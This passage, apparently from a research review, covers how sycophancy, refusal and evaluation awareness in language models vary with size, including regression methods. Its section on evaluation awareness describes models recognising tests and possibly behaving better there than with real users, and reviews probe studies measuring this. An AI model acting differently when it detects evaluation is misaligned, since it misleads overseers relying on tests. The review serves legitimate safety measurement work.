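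None of these reports measures how distillation affects sycophancy or refusal across sizes. A student trained to copy its teacher's probabilities may also copy its habits, which would make small models resemble large ones and flatten the within-family slope. It could also learn the teacher's phrasing without its judgement, which would make the slope too steep. A jump in the flip rate between Qwen3 14B and 32B could therefore come from the change in training method rather than from size. The five dense models from 0.6B to 14B give a cleaner comparison and still cover almost 1.4 units of log10 size. All six dense base models can be used to study behaviours that base models show. Gemma 2 has no similarly clean subset because its two distilled models were trained on different numbers of tokens.

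Post-training can bias a trend even when it is the same for every model size. If larger models learn more from the same preference data, the within-family slope includes that difference. This isn't a problem for a developer who will reuse the same post-training, but another developer can't expect to get the same slope.

### Prompts, formats and the ability to take the test

A chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each family has its own, and using the wrong one gives a model input its training didn't cover. The Gemma team scored several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under 12 combinations of formatting and scoring. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for Gemma 2 2B, about 1 point for the 9B and 27B models, and 6.9 points for Mistral 7B, from another developer. A careless choice of format could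 therefore change scores much more in one family than in another, and a little more in small models than in large ones.

Qwen3's template also controls whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model does this by default, and a flag in the prompt turns it off. A study that sends one plain prompt to every family would compare Qwen3 with reasoning against other families without it. Running Qwen3 in both modes shows how much of the difference between Qwen3 and the other families comes from this setting.

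A model also needs some minimum ability before a test can measure anything else about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable under several question formats during one training run. Facts could be retrieved by sentence completion from step 70,000, by multiple choice from step 99,000, and by multiple choice with a negated question only from step 868,000.

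Models that can't yet take a test can create a false trend with size. Consider a sycophancy test with two lettered options, one of which matches the user's stated opinion. A model that can't yet use the letters picks at random and appears sycophantic 50% of the time. If size has no effect on sycophancy among the competent models in the family, and they all agree with the user 70% of the time, the plot still rises from 50% to 70% with size, or falls to 30% if they all agree 30% of the time. The analyst could identify the models that can't take the test by asking the same questions without the user's opinion, and then leave them out.

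The flip rate has a subtler version of this problem because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. A small model's correct answers are mostly to easy questions, so small and large models are scored on different questions unless the analyst uses only those that all the models first got right.

### Training on the test task

Families acquire these test-taking abilities at different sizes, partly because developers now prepare models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. For example, a model may be trained on multiple-choice questions, which isn't cheating because it never sees the ones in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They tested how much it matters with 56 base models from 70M to 70B parameters, mainly on MMLU and the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K.

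They divided the models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θ · new + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log compute passes the threshold c, then rises with slope α. The variable "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

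They then gave every model the same further training before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. Older models improved a lot, some of them from chance level, while newer ones gained little. The estimated advantage of newer models fell to roughly zero on both benchmarks. On MMLU, using the best of five learning rates for the newer models only moved the estimate from −0.5 to just +0.5 points.

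This doesn't prove that earlier practice caused the original gap, so they tried to recreate it by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones, and further training of both the copies and the originals removed the difference.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. Newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. When the questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models did much better than older ones. Scoring MMLU by answer text removed their advantage there. Newer models seem to have been better at picking letters, with little more factual knowledge.

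Before the extra training, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so the family's scores did not rise with size, and Qwen1.5 looked far better. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 followed nearly the same trend. Among the older models, the compute needed to score above chance on MMLU fell from about 10²² operations (the scale of Pythia 6.9B) to 6 × 10²⁰ (the scale of Pythia 410M). A family's slope on a benchmark can therefore depend on a modest amount of extra training that has little to do with size.

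On two harder benchmarks, however, equal training reduced the gap by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (the hardest MATH problems), and the remaining gap was still statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice data fitted these tests poorly, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and the practice questions mostly had four. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. In a separate regression on the adjusted GSM8K scores, the standard error of the newness effect was 3.2 points, so the regression could have missed a real advantage of several points.

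The newness term also includes the effect of anything else that differs between the groups. Dividing the models by whether they trained on Chinese as well as English gave gaps of 9 and 12 points, and equal training removed those gaps too. The evidence that practice is the cause therefore comes mainly from the fine-tuning experiments.

### Would equal fine-tuning work for safety?

The study concerns capabilities, and mentions safety only to say that trends in specially trained models might be preferable for that purpose. Its remedy, fine-tuning, works because a model's score beforehand understates what it can do. But for refusal or sycophancy, we usually want to know what a model does by default. Training every model on 100,000 refusals would probably bring refusal rates near 100% at every model size, which would reveal nothing about the models people use.

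The remedy also requires every model to get enough practice that earlier differences stop mattering. On MMLU, a small model still scores below a large one after that much practice, because practice doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Small models may face no such limit on a disposition such as refusal. If a 1B model and a 70B model can both learn to refuse nearly everything, that much practice removes the trend with size along with the confounder.

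Teaching every model to answer lettered multiple-choice questions could change how sycophantic the models are, even if the training material is factual and contains no opinions, since instruction tuning by itself made PaLM more sycophantic. A researcher who does this should therefore measure sycophancy in ordinary conversation before and after, to check whether the training has changed the behaviour under study.

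Changing the test is less risky than changing the model. Scoring MMLU by answer text removed the gap between newer and older models without changing any weights, and a sycophancy test could use free-form answers instead of letters. This also works for closed models that outsiders can't fine-tune, if the test needs only their written answers.

Equal fine-tuning does suit a different estimand, which is how a behaviour varies with size after a fixed course of safety training. Howe and colleagues came close to this when they attacked spam filters built from models of many sizes, because every model had the same task. To study refusals this way, a researcher would need a training course mild enough to leave some failures at every size. The results would show whether larger base models respond better to the same training. A developer could use them to forecast its own next model only if its post-training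 resembled that course.

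## Does evaluation awareness rise with model size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better there than it does with real users, which would make the test misleading. Two studies tested whether this ability grows with model size, using nearly the same method, and reached opposite conclusions. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported a power law that held across model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such law within families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites the 2025 paper for the unqualified claim that the ability grows with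 model size.

### How the probes work

Both studies adapt a method from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who applied it to one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It starts from about 200 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair ask the model whether it knows it is undergoing an evaluation and offer two lettered answers. One text ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer ℓ produces a vector of activations for every token. The probe for that layer is a difference of means,

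v_ℓ = (mean activation at the "yes" letters) − (mean activation at the "no" letters),

rescaled to length 1. To score a new prompt, the researchers take the dot product of v_ℓ with the activation at each token and average over the prompt.

They then score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt in which the test prompt scores higher. If three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two ordinary ones score 0.7 and 0.1, the test prompt scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The full dataset gives 40,000 pairs. Each layer has its own AUROC, and they report the highest. For Llama 3.3 70B, Nguyen and colleagues obtained 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.517 for random directions.

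### The two sets of results

In the abstract of the power-law paper, Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models in four families, but they name only ten from those families: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.27B to 27B, two sizes each of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They plotted how far each model's best AUROC was from 0.5 and drew a rising curve through the points. They give no exponent for the power law and no margin of error. They also tested Qwen 2.5, but left it out of the main fit.

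Manek tested 11 models and reported the highest AUROC itself. The slopes here are least-squares fits to those figures, per tenfold increase in parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Peak AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 | −0.38 |

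With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025 by a standard formula. Gemma 2's fall of 0.17 is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Qwen's line is nearly flat, but its dip at 7B also looks larger than chance would produce.

A line fitted through all 11 of Manek's models, ignoring family, falls by 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. This is therefore not a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a rise across families would hide falls within them. The between-family slope (−0.18) and the average within-family slope (−0.05) are both negative, and only 15% of the variance in log size lies between the three families.

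Pooling families is also a less likely explanation for the power-law study's result than it first appears. For the ten models that Chaudhary and colleagues name, 29% of the variance in log size lies between families. Gemma 3 covers such a wide range of sizes that its own slope would get 57% of the weight in a straight line fitted to all ten. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 would share the remaining 14%, and GPT-OSS has no slope of its own. Differences between families could tilt the line, but it would mostly reflect Gemma 3's slope.

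### Qwen, and the families only one study tested

The two studies largely agree on Qwen 2.5. An appendix to the power-law paper reports that Qwen's signal did not increase with size, as Manek also found, and both studies place the 32B model's peak at the second layer. But Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its signal was strongest in unusual layers, and they cited earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. They already knew that the family did not fit the trend, and leaving out a family after seeing its pattern makes a trend look more general than it is. They also kept Gemma 3 27B, even though it peaked at the third layer and they had compared it to Qwen.

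The reports of contamination concerned mathematics benchmarks, so Manek checked the awareness dataset directly. Given the first 60% of a prompt, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and Qwen did no better than the others. These prompts were also less predictable for every model than a comparison set. This is decent evidence that the models hadn't memorised the prompts, though it doesn't rule out general familiarity with writing about AI tests.

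Without Qwen, the two studies have no family in common. Both could therefore be right about the models they tested. Two later studies help because they ran similar probes on the same dataset. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, covered most of the relevant families. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, is a follow-up by the lead author of the power-law paper. Their tables of best-layer AUROCs give these slopes for instruction-tuned models, with Manek's alongside:

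| Family | Manek | Nayan and colleagues | Singh and Chaudhary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | – | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.15 (2B to 27B) | +0.03 (2B to 9B) | – |
| Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | −0.38 | −0.34 | – |
| Qwen | −0.01 (Qwen 2.5) | −0.02 (Qwen2), −0.02 (Qwen3) | – |

The choice of families seems to explain most of the disagreement. Evaluation awareness rises with size in Gemma 3 in both later studies, and Gemma 3 dominates the power-law data. Awareness stays flat in three successive Qwen releases, and its fall in Llama 3.2 replicates almost exactly. So Chaudhary and colleagues have good support for a rise in one family, but not for a law that holds across families. Manek has good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence that awareness declines in Gemma 2, since Nayan and colleagues found a slight rise from 0.687 to 0.707 between the 2B and 9B models. They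 did not report a probe result for the 27B.

Even a slope that replicates may reflect distillation in Gemma 2 or pruning in Llama 3.2 rather than size. Llama 3.2 also has only two sizes here, less than half a unit of log size apart, so its slope of −0.38 is a poor basis for extrapolation. In Gemma 3, the rise seems to depend on post-training. The base models share their pretraining with the tuned ones, but their values went from 0.761 at 1B to 0.773 at 4B and 0.696 at 12B, a slope of −0.06.

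The rise in Gemma 3 doesn't fit a power law well either. A power law would multiply the distance from 0.5 by the same factor for every tenfold increase in size. In Singh and Chaudhary's data, the distance roughly doubles from 0.12 at 1B to 0.25 at 4B, then reaches only 0.29 at 12B. Some flattening is inevitable, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

### Choices that move the slope

Subtracting 0.5 from every AUROC leaves a straight-line slope unchanged. The choice between the two measures matters only when some layer has an AUROC well below 0.5, which means that the probe separates the two kinds of prompt but ranks them in reverse. Chaudhary and colleagues count such a layer as evidence of awareness, while Manek's peak ignores it. In the tables from Singh and Chaudhary, the highest AUROC is 0.70 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.73 for Phi-3 Medium, a rise of 0.03. But Phi-3 Medium also has layers at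 0.22, so the rise in distance is 0.08. (The table lists 47 layers for Phi-3 Medium, which has 40, so there may be an error in that column.)

Manek warns that the sign of a score has no fixed meaning, because the probe comes from activations at a single answer letter while the prompt's score is an average over all its tokens. That would favour distance from 0.5, although Manek's own table doesn't use it. But an inverted probe is odd evidence of awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a model whose middle layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on one benchmark, while the same direction ran the other way on the benchmarks they had used for calibration. For distance from 0.5 to cancel the fall in Gemma 2, the 27B model would need a layer with an AUROC at or below 0.244. Manek's table doesn't list individual layers, so it doesn't show whether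 there is one, but the code and experiment outputs are public.

Taking the best layer favours larger models, which have more layers to choose from. If layers differed only through sampling error, going from 26 layers to 80 would raise the expected maximum AUROC by little more than 0.01. Real layers vary more. Four consecutive layers of Gemma 3 4B have AUROCs of 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72, and the standard deviation across all its layers is about 0.08. With that much variation, the increase would be nearer 0.04, or less if neighbouring layers resemble each other. This bias could exaggerate a rise, but it is too small to produce the one in Gemma 3, and it can't explain the fall in Gemma 2 because it raises the scores of larger models.

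Chat templates may have a larger effect. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with three templates, the default gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. They used each developer's own template for the main results, which is sensible but means that template and family change together. The position of the answer letter also varies between families. Singh and Chaudhary found that reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or an end marker instead of the letter, so they had to set the position separately for each model.

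### What the probes pick up

All these slopes describe how well a probe sorts one set of prompts, and a probe can use any difference between them. Manek's main finding is that the probe works best near the last layer in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, but at the first layer in the 14B model and the second in the 32B. Manek suggests, cautiously, that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier. It seems more likely that the probe is separating the prompts by vocabulary. By Manek's description, the first layer's activations come from before the first attention step, when the model has not yet combined information from different words. Averaging them over tokens gives something close to a weighted word count, which can hardly reflect an understanding of the situation.

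Format is another possible cue, since test prompts often look like exam questions. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from casual chat, then rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark format. The probes labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When the training data included both formats in both contexts, the figure fell to 7.2%. The model's activations therefore contain some signal beyond format, but a probe trained without that balance may not find it. These probes were trained on whole prompts, while the scaling studies used "yes" and "no" pairs, so the result is a reason for caution about those studies but doesn't directly refute them.

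Nayan and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they ran probes built from contrastive pairs on Devbunova's format-controlled prompts. Gemma 3 had the best-supported rise, but on these prompts its tuned models scored 0.745 at 1B, 0.673 at 4B and 0.728 at 12B, a slope of −0.02 compared with +0.12 on the usual dataset. In Gemma 2, which fell in Manek's data, the tuned models rose from 0.631 at 2B to 0.718 at 9B. With only two or three models per family, neither new slope is strong evidence, but a power law for awareness in general should still hold when the prompts change.

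Within families, the explanations models give do change with size. Singh and Chaudhary asked models to decide whether a prompt came from a test and to explain why, then had another model sort the explanations. The share based on recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose from 1.5% for Gemma 3 1B to 32.5% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 4.5% for Phi-3 Mini to 37% for Phi-3 Medium. Most explanations still cited format or artificial-looking details at every size. A stated explanation may not match what the model used, but the increase suggests that larger models at least have more ways to recognise a test.

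### Asking the models directly

Manek also asked each model to label the same 400 prompts as evaluation or deployment, which tests whether the model can use the information that probes detect. Accuracy in Qwen 2.5 rose by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, although the probe trend was flat. In Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 77% at 2B to 51% at 27B. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe result of all 11 models, but it gave a usable answer for only 60% of the prompts and was right on 51% of those.

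Nayan and colleagues used whole chat transcripts instead of single prompts and found that AUROC rose modestly with model size across 37 models, by about 0.07 per tenfold increase. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Their results also conflict with Manek's on Gemma 2, since models of 2B or less did little better than chance and the tuned 27B model was among the best. Across their models, the correlation between the probe result and performance on the direct question was −0.11, which was not statistically significant, so one could not usefully predict the other.

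Results differ again for unprompted remarks about being tested. Heidari and colleagues gave models questions from an honesty benchmark and counted the answers with any sign that the model thought it was being tested. The rate was 5.4% for Qwen3 8B and 5.3% for Qwen3 32B. In Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 3.2% for the 7B model to 6.1% for the 32B.

The wording of a direct question can affect results as much as a tenfold change in model size. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Prompt format also affects results. On Nayan and colleagues' format-controlled prompts, the tuned Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Gemma 3 1B had the highest score of any model, 0.622.

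## How can each family be given its own trend?

A single regression can estimate both the within-family and between-family slopes, with a margin of error for each. Several standard versions exist, differing mainly in what they assume about families. The invented families D, E and F, which all improve with size even though the pooled line rises, show how much the choice of version matters.

### From one line to an intercept for each family

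The simplest regression ignores family:

y = α + βx + e,

where y is a model's failure rate, x its log size and e its distance from the line. The slope is the pooled slope, +11.8 points for D, E and F, which suits someone who knows only a model's size. But the usual standard error assumes that the distances e are independent, and models with a shared recipe tend to fall on the same side of the line.

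The next version gives every family its own intercept:

y = α_f + βx + e.

Statisticians call these intercepts fixed effects, because the regression estimates each one without assuming anything about how they are distributed. The slope is the same as if we had subtracted each family's averages from x and y and fitted one line to what remains. Differences in level between families therefore can't affect the slope, which is −10 for D, E and F.

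This regression assumes that all families share one slope. If they don't, β is only a weighted average of their slopes. A family with only one size adds nothing to the estimate. The fitted intercepts don't help predict the level of a new family.

Fixed intercepts also cause a problem when the behaviour is rare. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that can use software tools, analyses harmful outcomes with a logistic regression that has a fixed intercept for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes. The best-fitting intercept for such a model is minus infinity, so the analysis left these three out and used the other 27. Leaving them out is tolerable when comparing prompts, but a study of safety and size would lose its safest models. An intercept for each model also absorbs everything constant about that model, including its size, so a study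 of size needs an intercept for each family instead.

### Entering size twice

Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend starting from a regression that contains both slopes. With x̄_f for a family's average log size, its basic form is

y = α + β_W(x − x̄_f) + β_B x̄_f + u_f + e.

Here β_W is the within-family slope, β_B is the between-family slope and u_f is a family's distance from the between-family line. These distances are random effects, which means the regression treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread.

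This gives −10 and +20 for D, E and F. The within-family slope is the same as with fixed intercepts, but the regression can now include characteristics of whole families, such as the developer's choice of tokenizer, which fixed intercepts would absorb.

The economist Yair Mundlak published an equivalent form in 1978:

y = α + β_W x + β_C x̄_f + u_f + e.

Here β_C = β_B − β_W, which is +30 in the example. It is the expected difference in failure rate between two models of the same size whose families differ tenfold in average size. Family F's average size is ten times family E's, and at 10B, F's model fails 60% of the time while E's fails 30%. If β_C is zero, the two slopes are equal and pooling does no harm.

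Economists often use the Hausman test to decide between fixed and random effects. Bell and colleagues point out that it actually tests whether the within-family and between-family slopes differ. The test is weak when there are few families, because the between-family slope, β_B, is fitted to only one point per family. Failing to find a difference with four families is therefore poor evidence that the two slopes are the same.

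### Why random intercepts alone can mislead

A common shortcut keeps the random intercept but leaves out the family average:

y = α + βx + u_f + e.

This version has one slope for both comparisons, so it is valid only if the two slopes are equal. Put another way, a family's level must be unrelated to the sizes of its models. If they are related, the estimate is a blend:

β = (w_W β_W + w_B β_B) / (w_W + w_B),

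where each weight is one over the squared standard error of that slope.

Suppose models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of 5 points, and families scatter around the overall line with a standard deviation of 15. For the sizes in D, E and F, the within-family slope then gets 88% of the weight, and the estimated slope is −6.3, which matches neither the slope of any family nor the slope of the family averages. With no scatter between families, the estimate equals the pooled slope of +11.8. As that scatter grows, the estimate approaches the within-family slope of −10.

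Having more models per family, or a wider range of sizes, also moves the blend towards the within-family slope. But open families usually have few sizes, so the remaining bias can be substantial. A study that uses a random intercept for family may therefore not have removed the differences between families from its size trend. If the within-family and between-family slopes are equal, though, this version is more precise than the others because it uses comparisons both within and between families.

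### Random slopes and partial pooling

The most general version also lets the slope vary:

y = α + (β_W + v_f)(x − x̄_f) + β_B x̄_f + u_f + e.

Here v_f is the difference between a family's slope and the average, and τ is the standard deviation of these differences. The regression now estimates the average slope over recipes (β_W), the slope for one named family (β_W + v_f), and how far a new family's slope might lie from the average (τ).

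In simulations, Bell and colleagues found that leaving out random slopes makes standard errors too small when the true slopes vary. Suppose there are six families, and sampling error gives each family's slope a standard error of 3 points, while the true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A regression with one common slope would give the average slope a standard error of about 3/√6 = 1.2 points. The correct standard error also includes the variation between families, which makes it about twice as large, at √(3² + 5²)/√6 = 2.4 points.

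Random slopes also improve the estimates for individual families by what statisticians call partial pooling. If b_f is the slope from a family's own data and SE_f is its standard error, the regression's estimate for that family is approximately

w_f b_f + (1 − w_f)β_W, with w_f = τ² / (τ² + SE_f²).

In Manek's evaluation-awareness data, the scatter of the Qwen 2.5 models around their line suggests a standard error of about 0.03 for Qwen 2.5's slope and 0.14 for Llama 3.2's, which comes from just two models. If slopes across families average −0.14 with a τ of 0.14, the estimate for Qwen 2.5, which has six sizes, gives 95% of the weight to its own slope and barely moves. The estimate for Llama 3.2 gives its own slope only half the weight, so it shrinks from −0.38 to −0.26.

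An analyst could instead estimate each family's slope independently, which amounts to assuming that τ is infinite. This works badly in small samples. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, and explains that fixed effects for every pairwise combination would have overfitted. It therefore uses random effects, including a random slope for each model on fertility, the number of tokens a tokenizer needs per word. A family with only two sizes is an extreme case, because its line passes exactly through both points and leaves no residuals from which to estimate the error.

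Partial pooling assumes we have no advance reason to expect any particular family's slope to be unusual. If a developer has trained its largest models to resist sycophancy, pulling that family's estimated slope towards the industry average could make it less accurate.

The method also needs enough families to estimate τ. With very few, the software may return a variance of exactly zero, called a singular fit. This happened with simulated test scores in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026). The regression silently became an ordinary one and showed no clustering, although the simulation had clustering built in. With three or four families, it's probably better to show each slope separately and say that their spread is unknown.

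### Sycophancy in 56 models

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) applied fixed family intercepts to 56 open models with 0.3B to 32B parameters from Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, OLMo2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Each test item was a question with a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. To check that the model knew the fact, they kept an item only if the model preferred a without pressure and answered the question correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts.

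They then added one of 13 messages. Eight supported the wrong answer, for instance by citing an expert, stating the user's own belief or offering a bribe. These flipped between 17% and 55% of answers, and citing an expert flipped the most. The other five gave social context, such as the user mentioning that they were a professor, without supporting an answer, and flipped fewer than 1%.

The analysis rests on the margin by which a model favours the truth:

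S = log P(a) − log P(b).

Let S₀ be the margin without pressure and S_t the margin under message t. A flip occurs if S₀ > 0 and S_t < 0, which means the push, S₀ − S_t, is larger than the original margin S₀. A larger model could therefore flip less often because it starts out more confident or because the same message moves it less.

For each model they took the flip rate F under its most damaging message and fitted a regression of the form

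logit(F) = α_f + γ_a + (β + δ_a) log s + e.

Here s is the parameter count and a is the post-training stage, which is either base or instruction-tuned except for some intermediate OLMo2 models. Each stage has its own level and slope, while each family has its own intercept but not its own slope.

The regression explained 48% of the variation when fitted once to the original data, and a median of 59% across repeated resamplings of the models (R² = 0.59, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.78). The 48% figure is probably the better guide, because resampling duplicates some models and duplicates make a regression fit more closely. Size and its interaction with instruction tuning accounted for 76% of the explained variation in the original fit and 63% in the resamples, which is about 37% of the total variation in both cases.

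The slope in the regression is purely within-family, but size's share of R² also reflects differences between families. De Marez and colleagues divided R² among the predictors by averaging over every order in which they can enter the regression. When size enters before family, its share includes any differences between families that correlate with size. The share also has no sign and depends on the range of sizes in the sample, so it can't replace a slope in a forecast.

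The comparison of the smallest and largest models within each family is more useful here. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger one had the higher margin under pressure in 94% of comparisons. Among base models, it did in 81%, but their flip rates hardly changed with size, partly because larger base models were also slightly easier to push. This is good evidence that instruction-tuned models resist this kind of pressure better as they get larger, though some of the improvement could come from changes in training recipe within families such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

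### Why the 7-point benefit is both firm and fragile

The study also compared 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4B parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. Above 7B, every statistical test favoured instruction tuning, and below 7B none showed a reliable benefit. When tuning hurt a small model, it worsened the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 points, compared with a median improvement of 9 points when it helped.

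The 7B boundary is the median size of the pairs, so it shouldn't be read as a precise threshold. Only Gemma 2 and OLMo2 had a single crossover from harm to benefit. In the other four families, the effect went back and forth with size.

On items that both members of a pair had passed, instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, a benefit of 7.0 points. The 95% interval for this benefit was 5.2 to 8.9 points when De Marez and colleagues resampled the 87 questions, but the benefit was not distinguishable from zero when they resampled the 23 model pairs.

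Both results can be right because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Resampling questions keeps the same 23 pairs every time, so it shows whether these models would give similar results on other questions. Resampling pairs shows whether other models would give similar results, which depends on how many small models the sample happens to include. Suppose tuning reduces flips by 22 points in 17 pairs and increases them by 35 points in the other six. The average is a reduction of 7 points, but the interval for a new set of pairs runs from a reduction of about 18 points to an increase of 4. More questions would not narrow that interval much, since the variation is between models.

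The same distinction applies to regressions that treat models as fixed effects and questions as random effects, as Mandujano Reyes recommends for comparing a given set of models. The resulting intervals cover new questions put to the same models. For a claim about instruction tuning in general, the intervals must also cover new models, and for a claim about new developers, they must cover new families.

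### Scaling slopes on a leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data: over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The leaderboard covers six capability benchmarks and no safety behaviours, but the analysis shows what random slopes can reveal. They grouped scores by architecture (the underlying model and its generation, which is the nearest thing to a family), benchmark, contributor and type of deployment, such as chat models. Each grouping, and nearly every combination of groupings, had its own random intercepts and slopes:

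score = μ + βx + Σ_S (u_S + v_S x) + ε,

where S runs over the groupings. They then defined the reliability of the average slope as

R = β² / (β² + Σ_S τ_S²),

where τ_S² is the variance in slopes due to grouping S. R is near 1 when all the slopes are nearly equal, and 0.5 when their standard deviation is as large as their mean. The raw scores gave 0.53, which means a standard deviation of 94% of the mean. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative.

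Much of the variation in size slopes comes from sources other than architecture, so transferring a trend between families is more promising than the overall variation suggests. Benchmarks account for 30% of the slope variance, contributors for 17% and architectures for only 13%. The formula would give a reliability of 0.90 if architecture were the only source of variation, and 0.76 if the sources were architecture, contributor and the combination of the two. The size slope also depends a good deal on what the test measures, so a trend in one safety behaviour is a doubtful guide to another.

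However, the regression doesn't separate size differences within groups from those between groups, so its average slope may be one of the blends described above. It also assumes that a group's slope is unrelated to its intercept. When Hardy and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the fit was singular.

In a second analysis they replaced raw scores with abilities inferred from the answers to individual questions:

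logit P(correct) = a_j g + c_j h_k − b_j.

Here g is a model's general ability, h_k is its specific ability on benchmark k, and b_j is the difficulty of question j. The coefficients a_j and c_j measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. General ability rose by 1.05 units per tenfold increase in parameters, with a reliability of 0.97.

Part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 comes from separating the benchmarks. General ability captures what the benchmarks have in common, so differences in how their scores change with model size move into the specific abilities. The slopes for those abilities are much less stable, with reliabilities ranging from 0.05 for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, to 0.57 for MMLU-Pro.

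The other part comes from measuring instability differently. The formula for 0.97 has the same form, R = β²/(β² + τ²), and Hardy and colleagues define τ² there as the variance in slopes between contributors. But they calculate it from how much the estimated slope changed when they drew different sets of questions and kept the models fixed. A reliability of 0.97 therefore means that other questions would give almost the same slope for general ability. It is not evidence that developers share that slope, just as resampling questions could not show that the benefit of instruction tuning would extend to new models. They warn in a footnote that the two reliabilities are not directly exchangeable, though they contrast them in the abstract.

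The ability to follow explicit instructions, which IFEval tests, is the closest of the specific abilities to a safety behaviour, and it comes largely from post-training. After controlling for general ability, the IFEval slope against size was −0.08, while the label for chat templates and instruction tuning was associated with a gain of 1.82. If refusal behaves in the same way, differences in post-training could easily outweigh the effect of size.

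### A template to adapt

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, provide a compact example of a random-slope regression. Their benchmark contains exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They wanted to know whether larger open models have a smaller gap between English and the original language, and used questions whose answers don't depend on the region:

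logit P(correct) = β₀ + b₀_f + u_l + v_i + (β₁ + b₁_f) log N + β₂c + β₃c log N.

N is the parameter count, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. Family f has a random intercept b₀ and a random slope b₁, while language l and question i have random intercepts only. In the notation of common statistics software, this takes one line:

`correct ~ logN * c + (1 + logN | family) + (1 | language) + (1 | item)`

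Each bracket lists what may vary, followed by the grouping over which it varies. The average slope was 0.43, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.73, so larger models were more accurate. The interaction β₃ was 0.08, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.45, which leaves open whether the language gap narrows with size. The slopes for individual families, after partial pooling, were:

| Family | Models | Slope |
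|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
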